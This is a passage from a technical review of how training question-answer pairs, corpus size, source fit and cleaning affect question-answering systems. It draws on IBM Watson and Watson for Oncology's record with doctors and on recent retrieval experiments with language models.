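Language models also complicate testing, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Joshi and colleagues ran their program three times on 100 questions without changing anything, and the average number of gaps it found per question varied by about 5%. Before testing a new source, a team can run the unchanged system twice and count how many answers switch between right and wrong. If many do, the team will need more questions, or several runs of each version, to detect a small effect from the source.

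## Choosing training questions and cases, and the record of Watson for Oncology

A new source improves a system's answers only if the system weights the source's evidence sensibly. Watson learned its weights from question-answer pairs, so the people who chose the pairs influenced how much each kind of evidence counted. IBM later applied the same idea to Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, by training it on descriptions of patients and the treatments that specialists preferred for them.

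### How a pair changes the weights

Gondek and colleagues tried several ways of learning from candidate answers labelled right or wrong, including neural networks and decision trees. Logistic regression, the formula that turns a candidate's scores into a confidence, consistently worked best. A standard way to fit this formula is to go through the labelled candidates one at a time and adjust every weight slightly:

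$$\Delta\beta_m = \eta\,(y - f(x))\,x_m$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right candidate and 0 for a wrong one, $f(x)$ is the confidence that the current weights produce, $x_m$ is the candidate's score for one kind of evidence, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The update raises the weights on evidence that favors a right candidate when its confidence is low, and lowers the weights on evidence that favors a wrong candidate when its confidence is high.

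A mistake in the answer key therefore does the most damage when the system is confident and right. Beller and colleagues give the example of a question asking who created the sitcom *30 Rock*. Documents name its creator in at least five ways, including "Tina Fey", "Ms. Fey" and "Fey". If the system proposes "Fey" with a confidence of 0.8 and the key lists that form, the difference $y - f(x)$ is 0.2, and the weights move a little in the right direction. If the key lists only "Tina Fey", the difference is −0.8, and the weights move four times as far in the wrong direction.

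A single wrong label among millions hardly matters, but an answer key that never lists surnames would repeat the error across many questions about people, and the system would learn to avoid a form of answer that most users accept. Watson reduced this problem by merging many variants of a name before ranking them, but its software for detecting equivalent names also made mistakes.

The mix of questions matters too, because evidence that helps with one kind of question can be useless for another. Gondek and colleagues trained separate weights for different classes of clue. Some classes, such as clues that ask for a translation, were rare on *Jeopardy!*, so the team had to supplement their few examples with what the system had learned from other clues. The team also had to retrain the weights whenever it added or changed a component, and it used this training software in more than 7,000 experiments.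 A flaw in the training pairs could therefore have distorted the team's judgment of many components.

### What makes a good pair

For Watson Discovery Advisor, the commercial version of the *Jeopardy!* system, customers' training sets ranged from several hundred question-answer pairs to many thousands. Beller and colleagues found that more pairs usually helped. Wollowski (2016) reports in *Training Watson* that IBM recommended 300 to 400 answers with four or five questions each, or 1,200 to 1,600 pairs, for students training their own copy of Watson. Several questions per answer expose the system to different wordings.

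Beller and colleagues list ten common mistakes in writing question-answer pairs. Several of them produce questions without a single identifiable answer. "Who won the World Cup?" could refer to football, cricket, rugby or chess, to the men's or the women's event, and to any year. The expected answer could even be the player who scored the winning goal. If the question writer had one tournament in mind, the answer key marks correct answers about all the others as wrong, and the system cannot learn from the question which tournament the writer meant. Opinion questions and questions with missing context cause similar problems.

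Other mistakes produce questions that have a clear answer but that no user would ask, such as trick questions, overly detailed ones and questions from outside the customer's field. *Jeopardy!* clues are a poor model for most customers. A clue might describe Paris as the home of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France, which gives a system two ways to find it, while a user would ask only for the capital of France. In small samples, search queries generated from Quiz Bowl questions averaged 69.2 terms, while those from the product's own training questions averaged 8.6. Weights learned from the long questions could depend on more matching words than a short question provides.

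A good set of training questions also has to vary in grammar and cover the customer's topics, but it does not have to contain the answers users will need. In a set of 5,045 simulated user questions, more than 65% of the answers belonged to only one question, so a system that only memorized answers would fail on most new questions.

Beller and colleagues tested a program that learned to match a question's text to one of the answers in its training set. It scored 84.6% on history questions from a Quiz Bowl collection in which each answer had about nine questions. The test also contained 26 questions whose answers were absent from the training set, and the program got all of them wrong. Watson Discovery Advisor answered 20 of the 26 because it could find new answers in its corpus and needed the training questions and answers only to learn how to rank candidate answers.

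### Pairs written by software

Writing thousands of question-answer pairs takes people a long time. In *Training IBM Watson using Automatically Generated Question-Answer Pairs*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2016) tested whether software could write them instead. They started from 30 million pairs that a neural network had generated from facts in the Freebase database. They had to select at most 1,000 of these, the limit for their academic version of Watson.

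They kept questions about the ten nations that appeared most often, which left about 1.85 million. Then they required each question to mention something that the nation's Wikipedia page linked to, which left 7,060. From these they chose 400 for training and 100 for testing, rejecting illogical ones such as "Where was country born?". Six researchers wrote another 400 training questions and 100 test questions by hand from the same Wikipedia pages.

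Lee and colleagues trained one copy of Watson on each set and a third copy on both. The share of test questions that each copy answered exactly as the key did was:

| Training pairs | Automatic test questions | Hand-written test questions |
|---|---|---|
| 400 automatic | 41% | 17% |
| 400 hand-written | 7% | 27% |
| All 800 | 39% | 34% |

Each copy did best on the kind of question it had trained on. The automatically generated questions had nearly identical structures, and some, such as "What is a place in Japan?", had many right answers. The hand-written ones were more varied, and some asked for reasons, such as why Canada's population had grown quickly.

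The right-hand column is more relevant to a company whose customers write their own questions. Adding the automatic pairs raised the score there from 27% to 34%, but with 100 questions a difference that size could easily be chance. The combined set was also twice as large, and Lee and colleagues did not train a copy on 800 hand-written pairs, so the gain may have come from having more pairs rather than from mixing the two kinds.

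The third copy improved most in confidence. Over both tests, it answered 37% of the questions correctly with a confidence above 70%, compared with 14.5% for the copy with only automatic pairs and 5.5% for the copy with only hand-written ones. These figures contain at least one error, because they show the third copy answering 40% of the automatic test correctly with that much confidence, but only 39% correctly at any confidence.

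In the experiment, software wrote the questions, but people still filtered them. During training, people also looked at Watson's answers to every question, chose the best one and marked the text that contained it.

### How doctors trained Watson for Oncology

IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a leading cancer hospital in New York, agreed in 2012 to train Watson to help treat cancer patients. A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details, and the system sorted possible treatments into "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (orange) and "not recommended" (red). It also showed articles that supported its choices.

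Watson's training for breast cancer began with more than 550 test cases, according to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019). The hospital's experts scored the treatments that Watson proposed for each case, and IBM used the scores to adjust the system. Watson also drew on more than 300 medical journals and textbooks, and on literature and guidelines that the hospital had selected.

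Reporters from the medical news site STAT watched a training session on bladder cancer for a 2017 investigation, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Five IBM engineers met with three oncologists: a surgeon, a radiation specialist and a specialist in drug treatment. The group had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. More chemotherapy combined with radiation was another possibility. The radiation specialist pointed out that no trial supported a choice in every case, but the group still had to assign a color to Watson's recommendation.

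In later sessions the doctors would use records of the hospital's own patients to reinforce the training. The system learned which treatments the doctors preferred, but it did not learn from whether those patients had lived or died.

Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended this deliberate choice. He called the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience was the best guide where trials were lacking. A doctor who sees a rare cancer once a year could benefit from the judgment of one who has treated hundreds of cases. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on users knowing whose judgment they are getting. At a Florida hospital that used the product, the head of thoracic oncology said he described it to patients as "a worldwide consultation".

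Updating the training was also slow. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of a conference presentation, but that updating Watson meant adding both literature and cases. After nearly six years of work, the system covered seven types of cancer.

### The internal documents and the replies

In June and July 2017 Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, presented slides about the product's problems to colleagues. A year later, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) revealed parts of them. Norden put most of the blame on the training:

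- Only one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer.
- The cases were "synthetic", meaning that doctors had invented the patients.
- Nobody had used statistics to decide how many cases the system needed. For the eight cancers he listed, the number ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer.
- Some recommendations departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), which many American oncologists follow.

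In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label carries a warning that the drug can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously.

In *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018), IBM said this was "not an accurate or timely representation" of the product. The company said it had released 11 software updates in the previous year, with national guidelines for several cancers. It also said that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients.

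Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the bevacizumab recommendation came from a test of the system and that no real patient had received it. This reply covers only that example. STAT found no mention of patient harm in the documents, which is weaker than Morris's statement that no patients were harmed.

The hospital also defended the invented cases. During development in 2014, IBM and the hospital had started with the records of past patients, but IBM decided that invented cases worked better. Past records reflect older standards of treatment, and each shows only the treatment that one patient received. With an invented case, a specialist can apply the current standard and consider several options.

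Invented cases can also cover rare situations that a small sample of records might miss. Suppose 1% of patients have a certain complication. The chance that none of 106 randomly chosen records includes it is

$$0.99^{106} \approx 0.34$$

With 635 records, the chance falls to about 0.2%. A doctor inventing cases can include such a patient on purpose, but only if they think of it. With one or two doctors per cancer, few people could have noticed an omission. Jonathan Chen, a medical informatics researcher at Stanford, told STAT that he would want evidence that the invented patients resembled real ones.

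IBM's publicity made this harder for hospitals to judge. A February 2017 page on its website described a comparison with "thousands of historical cases", and in 2018 a senior vice president said Watson had taken in all of the hospital's historical patients and results. Norden's slides proposed two ways to improve the training. IBM could add cases until they reflected the hospital's actual practice, with a statistician setting the minimum number. Or it could base the recommendations on standard guidelines, adapt them to each country and label the hospital's own preferences separately. STAT could not establish whether IBM did either.

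### How often doctors agreed with Watson

Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendation matched that of a group of clinicians. Researchers typically entered past patients' details and compared Watson's options with the treatment that a hospital's specialists had chosen.

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies with a total of 2,463 patients in China, India and South Korea. For 52.7% of the patients, the specialists had chosen a treatment that Watson marked "recommended". In eight of the studies, with 1,807 patients, the figure was 81.5% when treatments marked "for consideration" also counted as agreement. The paper's counts by cancer stage add up to a slightly higher figure, 1,522 patients or 84.2%.

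*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson and reported a range from 23.2% to 95.83%. The extremes come from small groups. The highest figure represents 23 of 24 patients with ovarian cancer, so the true rate for similar patients could be anywhere from about 79% to nearly 100%. The review also lists a result below that range, 11.9%, from 5 of 42 patients with stomach cancer.

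Some of the larger or more detailed studies in the review show how much the result depends on whether the orange options count:

| Country and cancer | Patients | "Recommended" only | With "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| China, breast | 1,301 | 25.1% | 69.4% |
| China, colorectal | 250 | 80.8% | 91% |
| China, lung | 149 | 42.3% | 65.8% |
| South Korea, colorectal | 656 | 48.9% | 65.8% |
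| South Korea, stomach | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| United States, breast | 88 | 78.5% | 87.9% |

Published studies may also give too favorable a picture. Scientific American notes that paying customers or IBM staff took part in all but one of the studies available in 2017. An unpublished Danish study found agreement of about 33%, and the hospital decided not to buy the system.

Much of the disagreement between doctors and Watson came from differences between countries. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), the Korean study of stomach cancer, describes the 38 patients whose doctors had not chosen a treatment that Watson labeled "recommended". For 19 of them, the doctors used the drug S-1 alone after surgery, while Watson recommended chemotherapy with radiation or a combination of two other drugs. For another 11, who had a particular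 type of metastatic cancer, the doctors preferred a different combination of drugs. Three patients wanted to join a clinical trial, and three refused a drug that their insurance did not cover. The remaining two had medical histories that Watson had not taken into account.

Sometimes Watson did not offer a drug that local doctors used. In the Chinese lung cancer study, many patients received one of two drugs developed in China. Zhou and colleagues estimated that adding both to Watson's options would have raised agreement from 65.8% to 93.2%. Watson also recommended drugs for advanced breast cancer that China had not yet approved, and drugs that patients could not afford.

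A South Korean study of colorectal cancer shows how a change in insurance can affect concordance between Watson and doctors. When the national insurer began paying for biologic drugs, doctors began using them widely for metastatic cancer. Watson continued to put older chemotherapy first, and concordance for these patients fell from 64.2% to 20.3% because of the change in prescribing rather than any change in Watson's training.

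Details about individual patients mattered as well. In one Chinese study, Watson ruled out a drug combination because a blood test showed poor kidney function. The doctors suspected a temporary problem, repeated the test a week later and then used the combination. In another, a patient with lung cancer also had active tuberculosis. The standard treatment could have made the tuberculosis spread rapidly, so the doctors treated it first.

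In the review by Wu and colleagues, systems that follow published guidelines step by step often had higher concordance. A German program agreed with specialists on 99% of 1,873 prostate cancer cases, counting treatments it listed "for consideration" as agreement. A Dutch program agreed on 81% of 109 colorectal cancer cases, and the guidelines had no recommendation for 92% of the disagreements. The studies covered different cancers and patients, so they cannot show that guidelines are better training material than specialists' cases. High agreement is also unsurprising when the doctors follow the same guidelines as the program.

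The review includes 15 studies of language models. Agreement ranged from 16% for an early version of ChatGPT on ten breast cancer cases to 93% on 171 prostate cancer cases. Many of the studies used 20 cases or fewer, and they tested models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far behind current ones.

### Why agreement is not correctness

Watson's builders could check its *Jeopardy!* answers against facts. A cancer patient may have several acceptable treatments, and nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared with a different one. A concordance study treats the doctors' choice as the correct answer. If the doctors have an outdated habit, a system that shares it scores higher than one that gives better advice.

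A system can also raise its score by listing more treatments as acceptable. Suppose doctors choose among ten treatments and the system marks six of them green or orange. Even if it picked those six at random, it would agree with the doctors 60% of the time. Counting only agreement on "recommended" treatments is a stricter test, but it penalizes the system when two options are equally good.

Watson may have influenced the doctors' choices. Choi and colleagues state that the Korean hospital's team saw Watson's options before making its final decisions, but also that the team had already chosen treatments for these patients when Watson analyzed them. If the doctors saw the options first, some may have followed Watson's advice, which would have raised the concordance rate.

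In the American study by McNamara and colleagues, doctors avoided this problem by choosing treatments before they saw Watson's options. Three breast cancer specialists made 223 decisions about 88 patients and chose a green or orange treatment in 87.9% of them. The specialist who had once worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose "recommended" treatments 84% of the time, compared with 75% for her colleagues. That difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if Watson had learned one hospital's habits.

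The researchers also tested ten oncologists who mostly treated other diseases. These doctors chose green or orange treatments in 75.5% of cases before seeing Watson's options and in 95.3% afterwards. McNamara and colleagues call this an improvement in treatment decisions, but they measured it with Watson's own categories. The doctors moved towards Watson's advice, which improved their decisions only if the advice was good. The breast cancer specialists hardly changed their choices after seeing the same kind of information, which suggests that doctors with less experience of a disease were less able to resist an error.

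The tool in this experiment also displayed treatment and survival data from Cota, a company that collects cancer records, so the change may not have been due to Watson alone. Some of the researchers worked for IBM or Cota. Norden, who had moved to Cota, was a co-author, although he had warned in his slides that the design of IBM's concordance studies made negative findings unlikely.

A few studies compared the survival of patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice with that of other patients. In one on stomach cancer, the first group lived for an average of 30.0 months and the second for 16.4 months. But doctors may depart from standard treatment because a patient is too old or frail for it, and such patients tend to die sooner whatever their doctors choose. Wu and colleagues raise a similar concern about a study of colorectal cancer, in which the treatment of patients with advanced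 cancer matched Watson's advice less often and those patients also had shorter survival. Statistical adjustment can reduce this problem, but only for differences that the researchers recorded.

A randomized trial could have measured whether patients did better when their doctors had access to Watson than when they didn't. Norden told STAT in 2017 that such a trial was unnecessary and compared the product to a parachute, whose value is obvious without a trial. In his internal slides, he gave a different reason for not running a rigorous study at that time: the results could embarrass IBM and damage the business.

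### Texts, cases or software

The record doesn't show which part of the system caused its bad advice. Any of several faults could have produced the same recommendation of bevacizumab. Perhaps none of the invented lung cancer patients in the cases was bleeding, or the texts left out the drug's warning. The software may also have missed the bleeding in the patient's description, or had no way to put a warning ahead of a doctor's general preference for the drug.

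Published accounts also differ on how much the texts mattered. According to STAT's 2017 investigation, the recommendations came entirely from the training doctors gave the system, which searched the literature only for articles to display beside them. If so, better texts would have improved the supporting evidence but not the recommendations. McNamara and colleagues describe a system that produced its options from literature, guidelines and patient records, guided by the hospital's training. Wu and colleagues describe a knowledge base derived primarily from NCCN guidelines and the hospital's expertise.

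The concordance studies can't show which part of Watson caused the disagreement because each tested the whole product. In the Chinese lung cancer study, the two drugs Watson didn't offer would have accounted for about 27 of the 34 percentage points of disagreement. Its developers might have fixed that gap by adding cases, adding Chinese guidelines or simply extending a list of drugs.

IBM had separated such effects on *Jeopardy!* by running the same software with Wikipedia alone and then with all its sources. A comparable test in oncology would have kept the same software and texts but used cases from specialists at another hospital. Another would have kept the cases and replaced the American guidelines with Korean ones. IBM could also have usefully compared Norden's two proposals for improving the training by trying each separately on the same patients.

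### What became of the product

IBM eventually left most of the health business. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets to the investment firm Francisco Partners for an undisclosed price. The assets included Micromedex, a drug reference service, and MarketScan, a collection of health insurance data, according to Medtech Insight's *IBM Divests Watson Health Assets To Focus On Cloud And AI Businesses*. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Merative new name for IBM's Watson Health data resources* reports that the buyers launched the business as Merative that summer, with six divisions, including clinical decision support and real-world evidence. Watson for Oncology was only one of Watson Health's products, so the date of the sale alone does not show when it ended.

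## How much text to include, and what kind

Watson's added sources roughly doubled its corpus and made its answers more accurate, but that does not show how much text is enough. Size is also easy to confuse with fit, which is how well the texts match the questions people ask, and with cleanliness, which is how free the texts are of errors, duplicates and badly written passages. A hospital that adds a web crawl to its clinical guidelines gets a larger corpus, but probably also a less clean one, with many texts on subjects that no doctor will ask about.

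### Why repetition helps

Researchers were already studying how the amount of text affected answers when TREC's question-answering systems searched about a million news articles. *Web Question Answering* (Dumais, Banko and colleagues, 2002) describes a simple system that searched the web instead and looked for short sequences of words in the results. Its accuracy improved greatly as it analyzed more matching passages.

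A large corpus helps partly because it states the same fact in many ways. Brill (2001) points out that a small corpus may contain only a few wordings of an answer, so the software has to work out synonyms, pronouns and grammar to connect them with the question. In TREC's 2001 collection, only 138 questions had ten or more documents with a correct answer, and 37 had 25 or more.

Suppose a program can match one in ten statements of a fact to a question about it. If $r$ documents state the fact independently, the chance that the program can match at least one of them is

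$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^r$$

If each document independently has a 10% chance of containing the answer, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one document, 65% with ten and 93% with 25. Real web pages often copy one another, so each additional page helps less than these figures suggest.

Repetition also lets a system judge candidate answers by counting how often they appear, because the right answer tends to recur in many passages while wrong ones vary from passage to passage. Counting fails when many sources repeat a mistake or news coverage mentions another answer more often. For example, when Watson searched for the country that shares Chile's longest border, Bolivia scored higher than the correct answer, Argentina. Still, Lin (2007) concluded that the web's useful properties were stable enough for systems to rely on search engines for candidate answers, even though the engines kept changing.

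### How extra text hides an answer

*The Impact of Corpus Size on Question Answering Performance* (Clarke, Cormack and colleagues, 2002) studied the effect of size directly. Later researchers cite it as finding that accuracy fell once a web crawl exceeded about 500 gigabytes. Added passages can push useful ones out of the search results, as they sometimes did for Watson.

Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, measured this crowding by itself. The test used 143 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and one passage that contained the answer to each. Software mixed that passage with others chosen at random from the same collection, and a small embedding model ranked them all by how close their meaning was to the question. Only the number of other passages changed:

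| Passages in the corpus | Right passage ranked first |
|---|---|
| 10 | 69% |
| 50 | 62% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 500 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 34% |
| 2,489 | 27% |

Julka also reports that the share of searches with the right passage among the first ten results fell from 100% to 55%. The 100% is meaningless, because there were only ten passages to search at that point and the first ten results included all of them.

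The fall would have been much steeper if every added passage were equally likely to outrank the right one. With nine rivals, the right passage came first 69% of the time, which would give each rival about a 4% chance of beating it. With 99 rivals, the right passage would then almost never come first:

$$(1 - 0.04)^{9} \approx 0.69 \qquad (1 - 0.04)^{99} \approx 0.02$$

The measured figure was 56%, not 2%, probably because the questions differ widely. For some questions, hardly any other passage comes as close to the question as the right one, so the corpus can grow with little risk. For others, a few dozen extra passages are enough to hide the answer. The test did not include written answers, and a better embedding model would probably lose fewer passages.

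Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, did measure answers. They started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that are hard to answer even with a web search. Their annotators spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence for the answers, and the researchers kept the 830 questions that passed. The corpus had 100,195 documents, many of them included because they looked relevant but were not. The researchers then added a large collection of educational web pages, which brought the total to 9,771,311 documents, almost 98 times as many. They tested two language models with two search methods:

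| Model and search method | Accuracy, original corpus | Accuracy, enlarged corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, keyword search | 3.49% | 5.42% |
| Qwen3-32B, embedding search | 10.36% | 7.11% |
| SearchR1-32B, keyword search | 3.86% | 4.72% |
| SearchR1-32B, embedding search | 10.36% | 8.33% |

Embedding search became worse because it compares each document with the question separately, so the original documents kept their order and new documents could only push them down.

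Keyword search gives more weight to rare words, and it estimates how rare they are from the corpus. In the simplest version, a word that occurs in $n$ of $N$ documents has the weight $\ln(N/n)$. If "university" and "midfielder" each occur in 2,000 of 100,000 documents, both have a weight of 3.9. In a corpus of 9.8 million documents, "university" might occur in a million and "midfielder" in 10,000. Their weights would then be 2.3 and 6.9, so the search would favor "midfielder", the more informative word. Chen and colleagues think that better estimates of how rare words are explain the improvement.

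Embedding search gave more correct answers than keyword search on both the original and enlarged corpora, so the larger corpus was still no reason to choose keyword search. The changes also amount to only 7 to 27 of the 830 questions, and the smaller ones could be chance. Both models searched fewer than two times per question on average, whereas GPT-5 and o3 searched more than 20 times on the original corpus. A model that rewords a failed search may lose fewer documents as the corpus grows, but the researchers did not test the stronger models on the enlarged corpus.

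In both experiments, the starting corpus already contained what the system needed, so new text could add many competing candidates but few new answers. Likewise, a company with a complete set of its own product manuals has little to gain from adding a web crawl.

### Corpora as large as the web

When questions can be about anything, nobody can collect all the evidence beforehand, and larger corpora have been more useful. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built MassiveDS, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), about 83% of it from general web pages. They tested samples of the corpus in different sizes, always giving the language model the three best passages.

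On two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, accuracy rose steadily with the size of the corpus and had not leveled off at the largest size. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with fewer than 100 billion tokens to search, did better than the 13-billion-parameter version without a corpus.

A small corpus could still do as well as MassiveDS if it fitted the questions. On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 26.6% without a corpus and 34.6% with either MassiveDS or a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The Wikipedia copy fitted because the test's reference answers came from Wikipedia as it stood that year. MassiveDS contained hundreds of times as much text but did not raise the score further. On TriviaQA, whose answers come from the wider web as well as Wikipedia, the model scored 64.1% without a corpus, 72.9% with the better of two copies of Wikipedia and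 77.0% with MassiveDS.

These results show less harm from crowding than the experiments by Julka and by Chen and colleagues. The extra web pages could contain answers as well as text that competes with them. Shao and colleagues also found that the search tended to return passages from the right field. For medical exam questions, for example, scientific papers supplied a larger share of the retrieved passages than of the corpus.

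MassiveDS was too large for most teams, because searching it quickly would have required more than 12 terabytes of memory. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025), Lyu, Duan and colleagues tested how much of the text was necessary. They cut the main web crawl from 894 billion words to 172 billion with automatic quality filters, including one that selects pages of educational value, and combined it with 11 other sources, such as Wikipedia, books, research papers and forums. The resulting collection, CompactDS, has 380 billion words and needs 456 gigabytes of memory.

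The researchers compared the two corpora on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024. Averaged across the four groups of subjects, the model scored about 76% with CompactDS and 75% with MassiveDS. The comparison is rough because the search methods differed, but removing four-fifths of the crawl appears to have done little harm.

Google's index covers far more text than either corpus, but it helped this model less. The model averaged 51.3% over five tests with three passages from Google's results, and 54.1% with three from CompactDS. One reason was that the researchers' program could not open many of the pages Google listed. The two sources were about equally useful to QwQ 32B, a stronger model.

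A very large corpus can also look better than it is because it may contain the test questions. Lyu and colleagues removed any paragraph in the Google results that shared 13 consecutive words with a question. This lowered the model's score on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 46.4% to 42.8%. They used a less strict rule for CompactDS, which may have given it a small advantage.

### Which sources help a mixed corpus

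Lyu and colleagues also tested each source by itself. The table gives the average score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU, MMLU Pro, a set of admission exams, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH (competition problems). Whenever the model had a corpus, it received three passages.

| Corpus | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| ArXiv research papers | 48.0% |
| PubMed | 48.4% |
| Wikipedia, 2018 copy | 49.0% |
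| Books | 49.9% |
| Filtered web crawl | 50.0% |
| Educational text | 51.3% |
| Math pages and proofs | 51.6% |
| All 12 sources | 52.2% |

The best published average for the full mix is higher, at 55.1% without further reranking. But for that result the model received ten passages, chosen using a second, more precise search stage that the researchers did not use for the single sources. With equal numbers of passages, the mix was only 0.6 points ahead of the math texts, which make up 2% of its words. The true gap may be a little wider, because another comparison in the paper suggests that the math texts' 51.6% came from an exact search, and that they scored 50.7% with the approximate search used for the mix.

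The effect of each source varied widely by test, which the average does not show. The math texts raised the score on MATH from 46.9% to 52.7%, more than the full mix did (50.3%). Educational text slightly lowered the MATH score but raised the MMLU Pro score from 39.8% to 47.4%, almost as high as the mix (47.7%). A team whose users asked only about mathematics would therefore have done better with the small math source than with the mix. A mix is useful mainly to a team that does not know what its users will ask.

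Lyu and colleagues removed one source at a time from the mix. The average fell from 52.2% to 51.0% without the math texts and to 51.5% without the educational text. Removing any one of seven other sources changed the average by no more than 0.1 points. Removing a collection of about 50 billion words of academic papers raised it to 53.0%.

These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that a diverse corpus is critical. Two sources provided much of the benefit, and removing any one of most of the others barely changed the scores. Removing sources one at a time may understate their value, because the corpus contains two copies of Wikipedia and each can replace the other. In a separate trial, removing four weak sources together lowered scores, for example by 1.8% on GPQA. But with 448 to 5,700 questions in each test, every average has a margin of error of roughly 1.4 points,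 so most of these differences are too small to be sure of.

Better search could have improved scores more than adding another source. In one experiment, the researchers searched the corpus for 100 passages per question and picked the three that most increased the model's probability of giving the correct answer. On three of the tests, the average score was 55.0% without a corpus, 63.0% with the best ordinary results and 71.2% with these passages. No real system can choose passages this way, because the method requires knowing the correct answer. Some of the chosen passages may also have hinted at the right option without supporting it. Even so, the corpus seems to have contained a lot of useful text that the search did not pass to the model.

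Larger models gained less from the corpus. With ten passages, the average score rose by 6.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 2.4 points for Llama 3.3 70B, whose GPQA scores fell in physics, biology and chemistry. Both models are far behind current ones, which have learned more in pretraining, so a corpus of general knowledge may help less now. That doesn't apply to a company's private documents, which public pretraining text can't replace.

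### Medical papers, books and encyclopedias

For medical questions, the obvious choice is medical literature, but in these experiments it was not clearly better than general text. Shao and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MedQA, the set of medical exam questions, with one source at a time:

| Corpus | MedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.6% |
| Computer code from GitHub | 36.1% |
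| PubMed | 37.8% |
| Academic papers from many fields | 38.1% |
| Wikipedia, 2018 copy | 38.5% |
| General books | 39.8% |
| All of MassiveDS | 39.4% |

Books and encyclopedias may have done well because exams test established knowledge, which such works explain in general terms. A research paper usually reports one narrow finding and is written for readers who already know the background. But the gap between PubMed and the books is only two points, and the researchers give no margins of error for these scores. A newer model, Llama 3 8B, gained less on MedQA as the corpus grew.

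The CompactDS results are no clearer. PubMed alone left the model's score on GPQA's biology questions unchanged at 47.4%. Removing PubMed from the full mix lowered that score from 44.9% to 41.0%, but there are so few biology questions that this drop amounts to about three answers.

Neither experiment tested clinical guidelines or a collection made up only of medical textbooks, so the results cannot settle how a hospital should choose among such sources. Both experiments used exam questions, so they are weak evidence about answering questions on new research.

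### A corpus from the wrong field

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, tested fit and cleanliness separately. They recorded 40 Korean conference sessions, 19 on medicine and 21 on finance, and used a language model to turn the transcripts into about 2,700 question-answer pairs. The pairs served as the corpus, not as training examples. For each test question, software retrieved the three closest pairs and gave them to the answering model.

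Six small models (2.4 to 9 billion parameters) answered 115 questions about the sessions. Two stronger models graded each answer as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or incorrect (0). The average score was 0.231 without a corpus and 0.748 with pairs from the right field. With pairs from the wrong field, so that a medical question came with passages about finance, the average fell to 0.100.

The irrelevant passages must have caused this fall by leading the models to abandon answers they could have given without help. Crowding cannot explain it, because the wrong corpus contained no right answers to displace. Watson could not answer without its sources, so this risk is specific to language models. One precaution is to have the search return nothing when no passage is close enough to the question. Larger models may also be better at ignoring irrelevant text, but Shin and Kim did not test any.

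The low score with the wrong field also shows that the gain from the right one came from its content, since both had the same format and length. The gain is probably close to the best a corpus can achieve, because an expert or a language model wrote every test question from the sessions themselves, which made the corpus likely to contain the answer. Customers' questions would match a company's documents less closely.

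### Cleaning that experts preferred

Shin and Kim made four versions of their corpus by switching two cleaning stages on and off. In the first stage, a language model corrected each transcript by comparing it with two other transcripts of the same recording, and another model then wrote the pairs. In the second, software removed near-duplicates from the finished pairs, and a language model rewrote or dropped the weak ones. Six experts in medicine or finance scored a sample of 200 pairs from 1 to 5 without knowing which version each pair came from.

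| Version of the corpus | Experts' score | Accuracy of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 3.36 | 0.767 |
| Corrected transcripts | 3.46 | 0.706 |
| Filtered pairs | 3.46 | 0.785 |
| Both | 3.58 | 0.748 |

All six experts scored the fully cleaned version above the uncleaned one, and so did four language models on average. But the six small models answered slightly worse with it, with a difference of −0.020 (90% range −0.040 to +0.001). Before the experiment, the researchers had set 0.045 as the smallest gain worth having, so they could rule out a useful gain. Correcting the transcripts without filtering the pairs lowered accuracy by 0.061. This was the only effect of a cleaning stage that remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

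The filter probably made little difference because it mainly improved the wording. It left about two-thirds of the pairs unchanged, and its instructions forbade new facts. A language model can still find the fact in a sentence that an expert would notice is clumsy. The harm from correcting the transcripts is harder to explain, because the model wrote new pairs from the corrected text and only 1.3% of them shared a question with the uncleaned version. The corrections may have caused the harm, or the new pairs may have covered less useful facts.

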